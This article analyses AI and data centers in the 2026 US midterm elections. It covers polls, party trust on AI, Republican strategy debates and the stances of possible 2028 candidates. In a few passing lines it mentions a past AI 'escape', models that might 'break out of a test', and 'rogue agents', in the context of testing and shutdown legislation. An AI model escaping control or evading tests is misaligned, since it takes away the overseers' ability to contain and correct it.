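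Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved toward voters by growing more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won, but the shift was not enough for Abbott, who lost. The two races also differed in many other ways.

### Did voters care about AI or about data centers?

Pollsters got very different answers about AI's importance depending on whether they asked voters for their single most important issue or for anything that had influenced them.

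| What voters said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Cygnal, after the election |
| AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% | NBC News, October |
| The economy was the country's most important issue | About 40% | AP Voter Poll |
| Data centers were a major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% | Exit poll |

The first figure comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. He gave it at a *Newsweek* event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). AI came last on Cygnal's list. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites the NBC figure, *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) cites the figure for the economy, and *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites the exit poll.

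The answers are compatible. A voter can say that electricity prices are part of a larger cost-of-living problem, choose the economy as the top issue, and still count data centers as a major factor. But a voter can have many "major factors", so the 56% does not mean that data centers decided most people's votes.

Data centers mattered to some degree. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on them. Local voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 ballot contests. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, although Climate Power, the climate group that released the poll, wanted candidates to conclude that the issue helps Democrats (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group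 says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

However, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Democrats who advertised on the subject tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats less to attack. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in the hardest races were the most willing to try the message.

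CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans did not want a new data center in their area but still predominantly voted for Republicans. In ABC's figures, 93% of Republicans and 99% of MAGA Republicans supported the party's House candidates. Ballot measures let Republicans reject a data center without helping a Democrat, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little partisan difference in how places voted on restricting data centers.

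Voters were reacting to buildings, water use and electricity bills, and some of Buchanan's focus groups also worried about surveillance. None of these results shows that voters feared losing control of AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, came closest to describing a wider fear when he said voters felt the world was "less and less in their control", but he meant the pace of economic change.

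The candidates also gave voters little chance to express an opinion on catastrophic risk. A voter who wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, for example, had no clear way to support it by choosing a party. *Newsweek* found that the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress had similar scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Data centers were the exception. Republicans supported them more, averaging 3.64 on the magazine's five-point scale to the Democrats' 1.97. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, nearly twice what AI super PACs spent in total.

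### Which party did voters trust on AI?

In mid-September, the New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to handle AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. Rothschild reported that it was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led; they trailed by seven points on both the economy and immigration. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

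Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll had Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Democrats had about the same support in both polls, but Republicans had less in Quinnipiac's. Another 29% of Quinnipiac's respondents either saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion. If Quinnipiac made it easier to avoid choosing a party, that could explain much of the Republican drop, so the drop may not be a reaction to Trump's "hoax" posts, which came between the two releases.

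The low Republican share still suggests an opening for the party, because a voter with no opinion on which party is better may be easier to persuade than one who already trusts the Democrats. The polls do not show what would persuade these voters, though, because "handling AI" could mean protecting jobs, keeping bills down or preventing a catastrophe.

### What lesson did Republicans draw?

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety but could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. He saw safety, not just data centers, as an electoral problem for his party.

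His proposal is attractive to Republicans who want safeguards but not a fight with the president. Trump has already praised the accord, under which companies promised outside audits and controls on their models, so supporters of the proposal could present a law as finishing his work. The elite-cue research suggests that Trump's name would win over some Republican voters. A law could also outlast his presidency and give someone the power to punish companies that break their promises.

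The law would also turn a promise into the kind of binding rule Trump has resisted. The vote is weak evidence for Spicer's electoral case, because the accord would not lower anyone's electricity bill or stop a data center. Republicans could pass the law and still lose the voters angriest about AI. The better argument for it is that it might prevent another escape, which would hold whether or not it won an election.

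Christian Britschgi drew a different, free-market lesson from the election in *Reason* the day after the vote. He called the revolt against data centers a "moral panic" and thought Trump was right about their benefits. He believed voters had punished Trump's party for that position, but warned against attributing such a lopsided result to a single issue. On this reading, an unpopular policy can still be good, and Republicans should defend data centers or let local governments decide instead of copying the Democrats.

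That is a fair answer to a politician who wants to restrict data centers because they poll badly. It does not settle what to do about frontier models, whose dangers do not depend on whether building them brings jobs and tax revenue. Free-market writers have a separate argument about those models. The accord appealed to groups like the Cato Institute because companies would regulate themselves, and making it compulsory would remove that advantage and might give officials the control over AI that Sacks fears. Cato's assessment of the midterms, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), treats AI's role in the campaign, the ballot questions and the effect on policy as separate subjects. Republicans would need to make the same distinction to avoid treating a vote on a local data center as a judgment on model testing.

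Populists can read the same returns as proof that the party chose the technology companies over its own voters. Trump helped their argument in August when he wrote that communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Cygnal's respondents also partly supported this reading when they named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug makers, as industries Democrats should crack down on. But Republican voters mostly stayed with the party, so the returns are stronger evidence that it lost support among other voters than that its base revolted.

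Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also described well-funded accelerationist groups struggling to turn money into victories. That should make Republicans less afraid of Leading the Future. But the network has just over $20 million left, and its record in primaries gives cautious legislators some reason to keep avoiding a fight with it.

### What have the likely 2028 contenders said?

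Hawley was the first Republican with a long record on AI to respond to the election. On November 11 he moved from regulating how companies use AI to backing a nationwide moratorium on data center construction. He was the highest-ranking Republican to back one, according to a Politico report that Mathis cites.

A moratorium could slow frontier development by limiting how much computing power companies can add. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centers or build new ones abroad, and the models they already have would be no less likely to break out of a test. Hawley's earlier bills on testing and on liability for rogue agents are closer to federal rules for frontier models. At the *Newsweek* event, Persily said liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. He also suggested testing before deployment, which Hawley has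 already proposed, and incident reporting.

Vance warned about inequality in a speech at Samford University about a month after the election. This brought him closer to Hawley on workers, but wage policy would not contain a dangerous model. Before the election, he had not committed to testing, reporting or a shutdown power. Spicer's plan might suit Vance because he could support safeguards as a continuation of Trump's policy.

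The other contenders stated their positions before the vote. Cruz, who ran for president in 2016, favors preemption and distrusts the companies that ask for rules. He will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee when Democrats take the Senate in January, so he will no longer be able to hold up bills like Hawley's there. Rand Paul, who also ran in 2016, showed caution about new rules when he blocked Kennedy's shutdown bill.

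DeSantis, who ran in 2024, is the hardest to place. He has fought preemption as hard as any Republican, and blocking it would leave states free to regulate frontier models. But his own proposals dealt with harms to individuals, and his defense of state power doesn't show what federal rules he would support. He and Hawley, both strong critics of the AI industry, could face each other in a primary, but only Hawley has proposed that the federal government test the industry's most dangerous models.
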